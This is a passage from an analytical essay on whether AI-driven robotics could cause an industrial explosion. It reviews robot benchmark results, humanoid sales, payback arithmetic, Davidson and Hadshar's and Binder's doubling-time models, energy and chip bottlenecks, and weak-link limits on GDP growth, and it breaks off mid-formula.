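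Binder and Brooks therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brooks mainly disputes the claim that humanoids will take over existing jobs without changes to the workplace. When a reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job, he answered that her dexterity is at a very different level from what manual factory work requires. He added that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the work. Binder expects this kind of restructuring. Brooks also predicts that there will be plenty of useful robots with wheels, simple grippers and extra sensors within fifteen years.

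Brooks and Binder also agree on which tasks are hardest for robots. Brooks's example is reaching into a bag and finding the right object by feel. Binder's examples are handling connectors hidden behind panels, cables, and other floppy things. Factories still assemble bundles of electrical wiring almost entirely by hand. Binder thinks people may keep doing some of this work for a while.

Redesigning a workplace takes time and is much easier in a new factory than in an old one. If robots can do only work that has been arranged for them, they will spread only as fast as companies rebuild their workplaces, which could be much slower than AI improves.

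### How well robots performed in 2026

Robot models can score very well under familiar conditions and badly elsewhere. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on two sets of simulated tasks after giving it extra training for each. The model succeeded 96.9% of the time on one set and 41.4% on the other, where its success rate for picking up and placing objects was only 21.5%. NVIDIA warns that when training and testing use the same simulated environment, a high score may only mean that the model has memorised that environment.

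Success rates can also be low on real robots. In *VLA-REPLICA*, ACT succeeded in 18% of attempts when tasks were set up as in training and 8% when conditions differed. That gap could be due to chance, since ACT had only five attempts at each task.

PhAIL found a clearer effect when a camera was moved so that one bin partly hid the other. The share of items completed by GR00T, Nvidia's model, fell by 22 percentage points, though a person would hardly have noticed the change. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that models are generally more sensitive to camera position and the starting positions of objects than to lighting or background. *Colosseum V2* (2026) attributes such weaknesses to limited robot data, which supports Goldberg's argument.

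The best model in PhAIL, also π0.5, moved about half of the items before time ran out and needed human help every four minutes. It had been trained on every type of object in the test, so a warehouse full of unfamiliar products would probably be harder. In *PhAIL*, a later paper on the same test, Arkhangelskiy (2026) found that the best model took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the arm. This gap is larger than the fivefold difference in items per hour because he also penalises items the robot loses.

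More training data seems to help. The models did best with wooden spoons, completing 50% of them, and had nearly six hours of training recordings for these. They completed 27% of the batteries, for which they had just over two hours. But the test included only four types of object, and spoons may be easier to pick up than batteries.

These results may understate what the best robots of late 2026 can do, because PhAIL tested models that anyone could download in March, and companies keep some of their systems private. There is little reliable evidence about those private systems. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers and found that most tested each condition only 10 to 20 times and that none gave a margin of error. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. *X2Real* (2026) adds that laboratories use different robots and test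 procedures, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Demonstrations, sales and paid work

In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, published a list of household tasks that he thought robots could not yet do. Within months Physical Intelligence released videos of its robots doing most of them. The tasks included turning a key in a lock, washing a greasy pan and opening a thin plastic bag, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. The company says the robots worked without human control but admits that their grippers were too wide for a shirt sleeve.

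That was faster than an expert had expected. It also counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, since the robots used ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But a video shows only that a robot succeeded at least once. An openly available model from the same company completed just half of PhAIL's much simpler task. Holson has since published a harder list, which nobody had completed when Binder wrote.

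Some demonstrations provide no evidence about AI control. When the company 1X showed a reporter its humanoid, NEO, loading a dishwasher and folding laundry, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was operating it. Binder reasonably treats the demonstration as evidence of what the robot's body can do.

Humanoid robot sales are rising quickly from a low base. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024.

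Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, in An ninh Thủ đô, reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. According to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), a Chinese industry group claims more than 40,000 from China alone. The group may define humanoids more broadly, and it has an interest in a high number.

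A shipped robot isn't necessarily doing paid work. The federation says research institutions bought many of the 2025 humanoids, and companies bought others to generate training data. Carmakers, among the most important early customers, were testing fewer than 100 of them per plant. The Chinese group says the industry has moved beyond small trials into routine use, but Smart Analytics Global found that few of the robots were doing economically valuable work. There seem to be no public figures on how many hours a factory humanoid runs between failures.

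Safety is another obstacle. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot, because its legs can hit someone hard if it falls. Making a robot twice as large in every dimension makes it about eight times as heavy, so we can learn little about the safety of large humanoids from small ones that seem safe. Companies can avoid much of the danger by using wheels or keeping people out of the robot's area.

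### When a robot pays for itself

Robots don't have to be as good as people for companies to want them. The G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized one. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 and a robot that works around the clock at human speed, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the robot would do about $260,000 worth of work, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

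The table shows how this changes with a more expensive or less capable robot.

| Price | Speed compared with a person | Share of hours working | Value of a year's work | Time to pay for itself |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $30,000 | Same | All | $263,000 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | Half | Half | $66,000 | 5½ months |
| $100,000 | Same | All | $263,000 | 4½ months |
| $100,000 | Half | Half | $66,000 | 1½ years |

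Even a payback time of a year and a half would be good for a machine that lasts five years. But the calculation leaves out electricity, repairs, installation and supervision. If these came to $30,000 a year, the robot in the last row would take 2.8 years to pay for itself. Binder notes that installing and programming a conventional robot arm can cost several times as much as the arm. He expects AGI to remove most of that cost by working out the process itself.

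Supervision is the largest problem for current models. At the speed PhAIL measured, the best model does about $1.44 worth of work an hour. If each call for help takes a person half a minute, calls every four minutes cost $3.75 an hour, so the company loses money even if it gets the robot for free.

If the AI could only match a person operating the same arm remotely, it would do about $7.40 worth of work an hour. After paying for the same amount of help, the company would keep about $3.70 an hour, or $32,000 a year if the robot ran continuously. A $30,000 robot would then pay for itself in about eleven months, even though it would be four times slower than human hands and need help every four minutes.

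## How fast automated factories could multiply

Economic growth depends on how quickly robots, factories, mines and power stations can together produce a second set of themselves. A robot could pay for itself within a year and still do little for growth if the factory that makes robots takes ten years to build.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In their 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide this feedback loop into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, producing the one-off gain that Davidson and Hadshar estimate at about tenfold. Robots then take over the manual work, until factories can make everything they need, including the robots that work in them. Finally, atomic-scale machines build almost anything. In the second stage, many kinds of machine in many factories would make parts for one another, so the whole collection would reproduce without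 any single robot having to build a copy of itself.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves far more records for AI to learn from, and takes place entirely on computers.

They also expect it to run more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. Software is also much easier to copy. A company that has trained one AI system can soon run millions of copies, but the millionth robot needs about as much metal as the first. Software still depends on factories, though, because every copy of an AI system needs a chip to run on.

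The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. With today's machines and unlimited AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar think it could double in about a year. Their preferred method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth.

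Both figures are printed in billions but must be in trillions, a mistake that doesn't affect their ratio. Official statistics put US output at about $26 trillion in 2022, with manufacturing making up roughly a tenth. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses tables from the same agency to put all private buildings and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion.

If factories put new equipment to work as soon as they made it, growth would compound and the doubling time would fall from two years to 1.4. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour and building delays, and that better management by AI could speed up growth another two to four times. They therefore estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

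Their second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, which earns back its price in five months. But that price spreads the cost of the robot factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their makers would constantly need new factories and would have to recover the cost of each within about a year, so the factory's share of the price would be ten times as high. After allowing for this and the extra cost of building quickly, they estimate a doubling time of one to two years, which free AI labour might cut to about one.

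The paper's main text estimates that automated factories could double in about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The paper also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, so one to three years seems a fair reading of its evidence.

### Learning curves and the third stage

Davidson and Hadshar expect each doubling to be quicker than the last, because production costs fall as an industry gains experience. Economists call this a learning curve, where the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage every time total production doubles. If robots and factories become half as expensive to make, the same output can pay for twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

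| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---:|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to an investment firm that published no raw data | 1 |
| Computer and other hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |

They conclude from figures like these that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, the same number as for the whole economy, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots. The pattern has to end at some point, because if it continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into six years.

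The weakest assumption is that everything in the loop gets cheaper together. If robots halve in price and power stations don't, power stations soon make up most of the cost of each doubling. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this. Learning curves also come from industries where engineers had years to study one generation of machines before building the next. Abundant AI engineers might learn faster, but factories that double every few months would give them less time to see how machines wear out.

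The evidence for the third stage, nanotechnology, is much thinner. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit for machines. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as companies had built. Over that expansion, their learning curves cut the doubling time to a few days on conservative assumptions and a few hours on moderate ones. On the most aggressive assumptions, it falls below one second. That result mainly shows how unreliable the curves become when extended this far.

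Fruit flies show that a small self-copying system with a brain can exist, but they live on food that other organisms have already made, and they produce only more flies. A present-day solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an industry running on such panels could not double in days.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that people rarely work out how hard nanotechnology would be to develop. Epoch AI wants researchers to start by choosing a specific technology and defining it concretely. Until someone does that for nanotechnology, we have no good way to estimate when the third stage will arrive.

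### Binder's calculation for one industry

Binder ignores new technology and asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow with the production methods we already have. He calculates its von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate possible if the economy reinvests all its output in the best proportions. For an economy that makes only one kind of good, the formula is:

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *δ*

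Here *a* is the share of output that producers use up as materials and energy, *k* is the value of the capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year, and *δ* (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.6 and *δ* is 0.08. With $600 billion of capital, this economy produces $1,000 billion of goods a year. It uses up $500 billion of them in production and another $48 billion to replace worn-out capital. The remaining $452 billion becomes new capital, about 75% of the starting amount. If the economy grows continuously at that annual rate, it doubles in about 11 months.

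If people instead consumed $440 billion of the goods, only $12 billion would be left for new capital, and the economy would grow by 2% a year. Rich countries are in roughly this situation now. By Binder's account, we consume about four-fifths of what we produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital, because extra factories would have no workers, a limit that robots would remove.

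The result depends most on the capital requirement, *k*. If *k* were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the doubling time would rise to about two years. Running the same machines for 50% more hours would cut *k* to 0.4 and the doubling time to seven months.

### From one industry to 400

Real industries depend on one another. Suppose that making $100 of machines takes $40 of steel, and making $100 of steel takes $20 of steel. An economy that produces $100 of machines a year then needs $50 of steel, $40 for the machines and $10 for the steelworks. Suppose the machine factory and the steelworks each need $50 of equipment to produce this much. Together they use $100 of machines to make $100 of machines a year, so if nothing wears out, the growth rate is 1 per year and the economy doubles in about eight months.

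If the steelworks needed twice as much equipment, the total would rise to $150, the growth rate would fall to 0.67, and doubling would take about a year. The machine factory would be as efficient as before, but the economy would have to use more of its machines to make steel.

Binder does this for 398 industries. His main source is the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. Other official tables give the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. He adds public roads, water systems and power companies, then two new industries that supply robots and computing. In matrix form, he looks for the growth rate *g* and the mix of industries *v* that satisfy:

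(*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gBv*

The matrix *A* contains the inputs each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the capital each industry needs. *I* stands for total output. The left side is therefore the output that remains after production and repairs, and the right side is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at the same rate.

The method has a good record over short periods. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the tables, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. But that economy relied on human workers and grew by a few per cent a year, while Binder applies the method to one that would have to change far more.

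He gets broadly similar results for other rich countries. Using less detailed tables, he finds a rate of 0.54 for the United States and rates for the others ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts.

### What Binder finds

Binder lowered his estimates moderately in May 2026 after recalculating the costs of robots and computing. The table gives the revised figures, and each row adds to the costs in the rows above it. "Emergency use" means plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. "Non-stop use" means they run all 168 hours of every week. Binder expects robot factories to fall between the two.

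| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year, emergency use | Doubling time | Growth rate per year, non-stop use | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Building delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
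| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

The cost of replacing workers makes little difference if a robot body costs $30,000 and computing is as cheap as Binder assumes. If these costs were ten times higher, then by his calculations the growth rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time would lengthen from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but the reduction is larger than the table's allowances for mining and building delays combined. Binder therefore somewhat understates the effect when he writes in his August 2026 essay that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

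Consumption has the largest effect in the table, cutting growth roughly in half. Binder takes that figure from a standard economic model of how much people save, but he thinks competition could push saving higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

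### Why building delays matter more as growth speeds up

A factory under construction ties up steel and machines that produce nothing until it is finished. If construction takes two years, the same resources invested elsewhere could have grown by about 4% in an economy growing at 2% a year, but more than quadrupled in one that doubles every ten months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* Part 3 uses a simple economy to work out the effect. Suppose each dollar of working capital produces *A* dollars of new capital a year, and new capital takes *τ* (tau) years to enter service. The machines that start work today come from the output of *τ* years ago, when the economy was smaller, so:

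*g* = *A* × e^(−*gτ*)

If *A* is 0.8, the growth rate is 0.80 with no delay, 0.59 with a six-month delay and 0.38 with a two-year delay. If better technology made capital ten times as productive but the two-year delay remained, the growth rate would rise only to about 1.03, less than three times what it was. As in research, the delay limits overall speed once everything else is fast.

Binder's main estimate assumes that building materials sit for an average of six months before they are put to use, and equipment for one month. Since builders buy materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. That is optimistic for today's builders, who take one to two years to build most factories, but not for robot crews working around the clock, given that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

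### The move from today's economy

All these rates are for an economy already arranged for growth, unlike ours. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output but would make up about 17% in an economy arranged to grow as fast as possible. Construction would rise from under 5% to nearly 20%.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* Part 2, Binder models industrial growth with a planner who decides what each industry should build while keeping everyone's consumption at its present level. He measures progress by energy output because energy expands the most slowly of the industries that growth depends on. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, while energy output takes 2.4 years to double if plants run day and night and about four years if they keep their present hours.

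Delays and consumption further lengthen the doubling time. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes six months to enter service, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Across the cases Binder considers most plausible, the first doubling takes four to five years.

Tearing down or converting existing buildings would save a few months at most. Many of the buildings a growing economy wouldn't need are homes, which are occupied and would make poor factories. Starting small would not delay the process very much. In a simpler model, if investors put 13% of GDP into an automated sector each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve, because most of the investment soon comes from the automated sector's own output.

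Binder's estimate of four to five years is closer to a best case than a forecast, because it assumes a planner who knows exactly what to build next. Real companies would have to guess, bid against one another for the same machine tools, and persuade lenders. The estimate could also be too long, because it starts from today's economy. By the time AI can do all the necessary work, companies may already have built many more robots, chip plants and power stations.

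One commenter, reposting Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That description is fair because the method starts by assuming that machines can do all the work, which robotics researchers dispute.

### Work that only people can do

Even if people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who used to do the other nineteen could move to that one. That is a little over four doublings, and he thinks somebody will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

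The arithmetic works only if the displaced workers can do the remaining job. Suppose that job is repairing high-voltage equipment, and only a tenth of the workforce can learn it. Production can then only double before there are too few repairers. If a quarter can learn it, production can grow fivefold. The human share of the work therefore matters less than how quickly people can train for it. AI advice could speed up that training, though the laboratory trial with novices suggests that people also need practice.

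### Old data and better methods

The tables describe American factories in 2017, and an automated economy would run them differently. Binder agrees, but thinks this means his estimates understate how fast factories could multiply. In Part 3 he looks for faster methods that need no new inventions, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, before allowing for consumption.

Some of the changes are simple. Robots don't need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. He also expects an automated economy to use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment when the economy grows slowly, but if the economy doubles every year, the machine will be a negligible part of the total stock of equipment for nearly all of that time.

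He calculates from old tables that the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised both output per worker and the capital needed per unit of output. If robot labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and few machines may be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and many machines.

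The saving on offices is plausible, and it is the change Binder is most confident about. The other changes are less certain because many goods have changed so much since 1947 that he could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across the decades. Four to eight months is therefore better read as a possibility than as a correction to the main estimate.

An engineer commenting on Part 3 thinks Binder missed the largest time saving, making everything smaller. Most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, and the engineer estimates that a machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks. Small machines could multiply first and build full-sized ones later. But ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and nobody has built such a shop.

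### Chip plants and other specialised suppliers

An average over hundreds of industries can hide a bottleneck in one that all the others depend on. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, Binder's first post as copied to the forum LessWrong, suggested that advanced chipmaking could be that bottleneck. Chip plants are extremely complex and take a long time to equip, so doubling their output every year might be difficult however much money investors offered. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

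Binder replied, under the username djbinder, that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, and that building more plants would make up for long delays. He added that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that a chip shortage might be hidden inside a larger sector. His model of the transition has only 71 sectors, so that could well happen there. He later gave chip plants extra time to start up, and the overall growth rate hardly changed. But he left out order backlogs, reasoning that a backlog doesn't show how long a machine takes to build. This is reasonable for an economy that has already adjusted, but backlogs could account for most of the wait during the first few years.

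*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is more skeptical. It doubts that chip plants would multiply much faster over the following decade even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. This is a weaker test of Binder's view than it looks, because people would still do the construction and equipment-making. The argument applies more directly to the years before capable robots arrive, when a chip shortage could delay them.

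The number of chips needed is also very uncertain. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the central estimate, one server costing about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers. He accepts that growth could be considerably slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

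Chips are only the best-known case. *Toward deep automation* predicts that AI will transform production, but it describes the infrastructure behind manufacturing as almost invisible and enormously complex, and calls the idea of humanoid robots simply taking over factory jobs cartoonish. Official tables record what an industry spends on a special valve or chemical, but not how many firms in the world know how to make it.

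### Fuel, metals, land and heat

Metals look like a smaller problem than fuel. Copper is probably the most constraining of the common metals. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that by the time the economy is ten times its present size, they would be digging ore with about 0.15%, and each tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment. But mining is only about 1% of output, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

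Oil would run out much sooner. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that duplicating today's capital with present methods would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels. Building an economy five times the present size would take at least 2.5 trillion, more than remain. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

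An automated economy would therefore have to run mostly on electricity, which is a bigger obstacle than the main results suggest. Under emergency use, and before accounting for delays and consumption, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, compared with 0.70 in the table above. If delays and consumption reduced the solar figure by the same proportion as they do in the table, the economy would take nearly three and a half years to double. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of batteries is far too little for reliable power. He expects cheaper panels and batteries, which would help, but they count as new technology.

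*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that AI can't cause explosive growth at all, because greater efficiency leads people to use more energy in total and physical limits are already tightening. The limits are real but some way off. The world uses about 20 trillion watts. If nuclear plants released a hundred times that much heat, they would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An economy whose energy use doubled along with its output would reach that level after six or seven doublings.

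Solar panels add much less heat but need land. At an average of 10 watts per square metre, solar farms would have to cover about 1.3% of the world's land to match present energy use. After five doublings they would need about 43%. Electric machines waste less energy than engines, which might allow another doubling. Better processes could allow more, because present methods of making materials use more energy than the minimum that physics allows. Binder compares the two for 123 materials in Part 4. Thermodynamics therefore limits how long rapid growth can last on Earth, but it doesn't rule out the first few doublings.

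### Permits and buyers

Governments could stop an industrial explosion long before it reaches the planet's limits. In Part 3, Binder makes the strong assumption that AGI removes all regulatory delay. But delay alone might not matter much. In his first post, the growth rate is still about 0.48 per year, a doubling time of 17 months, even with an average wait of two years for buildings. Companies can also apply for permits years before they need them, but planning ahead doesn't help if a government refuses the permit.

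Binder doubts that refusals would last. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. He thinks even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could keep robots and AI out of every other country. His argument is persuasive for steel and machine tools, which many countries can make. It is less persuasive for advanced chips. Their narrow supply chain might slow an industrial explosion anyway, and the few governments that host the key suppliers could slow it deliberately by restricting sales to everyone else.

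Another LessWrong reader asked who would buy all the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Someone replied that automated factories can keep building factories regardless of consumer demand, and that arms races have no natural limit. The first reader responded that these are special scenarios, not a normal extension of today's economy.

People seem to want enough goods to absorb the first few doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, which is over three doublings. But if robots do most of the work, many people will lose their wages and, without some other income, won't be able to pay for these goods. Investors might then build less, or build mainly for governments and for one another.

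### What more factories would do for science

More physical capacity would help science most where researchers are short of equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think some technologies won't advance faster until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers lack the infrastructure for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also treats a "technology explosion" and an industrial explosion separately.

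AI research would probably benefit first. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, and works with robots to build more chips. The third loop needs factories and would give researchers more computing power for simulation and mathematics as well as AI.

Laboratories might multiply before the whole economy doubles, because machinery production grows within months in Binder's model and scientific instruments need only a small share of it. If the number of automated laboratories doubled every year for five years, there would be 32 times as many, and A-Lab's fifteen compounds a week would become about 480. Particle physicists could gain even more, since they spend much of their wait on the machine's construction. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the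 Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first circulated a beam in 2008. Robot crews and automated suppliers might shorten those 14 years considerably.

The gain is much smaller when the experiment itself is slow, because extra instruments shorten queues but don't make samples age any faster. Medical research would also run short of patients. An economy 32 times as large would have plenty of scanners and drug factories, but no more people with a given rare disease.

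## What each answer implies for economic growth

AI could raise economic growth by speeding up research, which gives workers better machines and methods some years later. It could also raise growth by doing ordinary work itself, such as keeping accounts, driving lorries and assembling cars. Slow experiments would mainly hold back research, while a shortage of capable robots would hold back both research and ordinary work.

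### Research or ordinary work

Leaders of AI companies usually emphasise research. Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all presented faster science as one of AI's greatest benefits. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect most of the economic value to come from AI doing ordinary jobs.

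Erdil and Barnett start with American growth from 1988 to 2022, when output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year. About half of the increase came from companies giving each worker more machines and buildings. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity (TFP), which is growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. In official statistics, private research accounts for 0.2 of those points, and Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 for public research. They therefore attribute 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth of the growth in output per hour, to research.

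A fifth probably understates research's contribution to growth. Companies buy more machines partly because research has made the machines better, so standard growth theory attributes much of that investment to the productivity growth that made it worthwhile. On these figures, research accounts for half of TFP growth. If half of the investment is also attributed to research, its share of growth rises to nearly half.

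Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. At those rates, doubling the labour supply would raise output by about 52%, and doubling research would raise it by about 9%. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, doubling research would raise output by only about 23%.

But doubling research takes far fewer AI workers than doubling ordinary labour. The United States spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, for only five times the effect on output. While AI workers are scarce, they could therefore add more to output in research than elsewhere. Erdil and Barnett doubt that companies would use them this way, because most of the benefit of a company's research goes to other people.

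They accept that AI that automated all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They think broad automation could make growth ten times as fast as today, or faster.

### Whether AI will replace researchers first

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI able to replace researchers could already replace most other workers. They judged that just six of the 14 tasks a US government survey lists for medical scientists require only abstract reasoning. Of the five most important tasks, only one does. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that an AI that could do all this could also do most jobs in shops, estate agencies and IT departments.

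This is a good argument about replacing researchers completely, but AI could speed up research long before it replaces them. For example, an AI that plans experiments for human technicians doesn't need to handle tissue itself.

The argument is also weaker for AI research, which takes place on computers. One published critique lists other reasons to expect AI companies to automate this research early: the researchers are expensive, regulation is light, mistakes usually do little harm, and the companies understand this work better than any other kind. OpenAI's heavy use of AI agents in its own research is some evidence for early automation.

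Erdil and Barnett doubt that automated AI research would keep speeding itself up for long, because AI researchers need both ideas and the computing power to run experiments. They point out that this computing power and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. If ideas and computing are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in American manufacturing, better software alone would bring less than a tenfold gain before researchers needed more chips. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research itself.

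Like Benjamin Jones, they note that better research tools have not yet caused an explosion of progress. A reader replied that the remaining limits were human. Scientists take decades to train, can hold only a few things in mind at once and can think hard for only a few hours a day. AI that replaced scientists completely would remove those limits, which earlier tools left in place. This is a fair reply, but replacing scientists wouldn't make experiments any faster.

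Other readers objected that output is the wrong measure. Automating research on chips or weapons could change the balance of power between countries even if it added little to GDP, and a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its contribution to GDP. One author replied that the claim was only about economic output. He added that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside research, so broad automation would speed it up too. Here he largely agrees with people who think physical access limits science.

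AI may also increase the amount of research without making it more ambitious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. In the paper's own model, AI at first encourages companies to combine ideas from distant fields. Once AI does enough of the research, rivals replace each new product so quickly that companies may prefer small, safe improvements. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that ten times as much research could produce less than ten times as much growth.

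### Why output can multiply while GDP rises much less

Suppose an economy produces only manufactured goods and care for the elderly, and people spend half their money on each. Robots then make ten times as many goods, while the amount of care stays the same. People already have plenty of goods, so they will pay very little for more.

The table assumes that total output combines as the harmonic mean of the two, as in Benjamin Jones's main research examples.

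| Goods produced | Care provided | Price of goods compared with care | Share of spending on goods | GDP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/100 | 9% | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1/10,000 | 1% | 1.98 |

The first tenfold increase in goods raises GDP by 82%, and the next raises it by only another 9%. GDP can't quite double, however many goods the robots make, unless somebody provides more care.

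The GDP column uses prices that statisticians keep updating, as they do for American GDP. At the original prices, the first increase would make GDP 5.5 times as large. Both figures cover the same goods and care, which is why Binder declines to convert his forecast of physical output into GDP.

Something similar has happened with computers. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. He shows in slides with the same title (2026) that information technology is still only a few per cent of the economy because its prices fell so fast.

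GDP can rise only a little even when the physical economy changes enormously. With ten times as many goods, the imaginary economy could build ten times as many laboratories or tanks, even though its GDP had not doubled.

### The weak-link models

Economists use the term "Baumol effect" for what happens when some industries become more productive and others don't: the ones that don't improve take up a growing share of spending and slow down the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI. In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, they write that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, growth can explode if AI automates everything involved in making both goods and ideas, but if a few essential steps are not automated, they can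 limit how fast the economy grows.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, ask how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Their answer is:

GDP afterwards ÷ GDP before = [1 ÷ (1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

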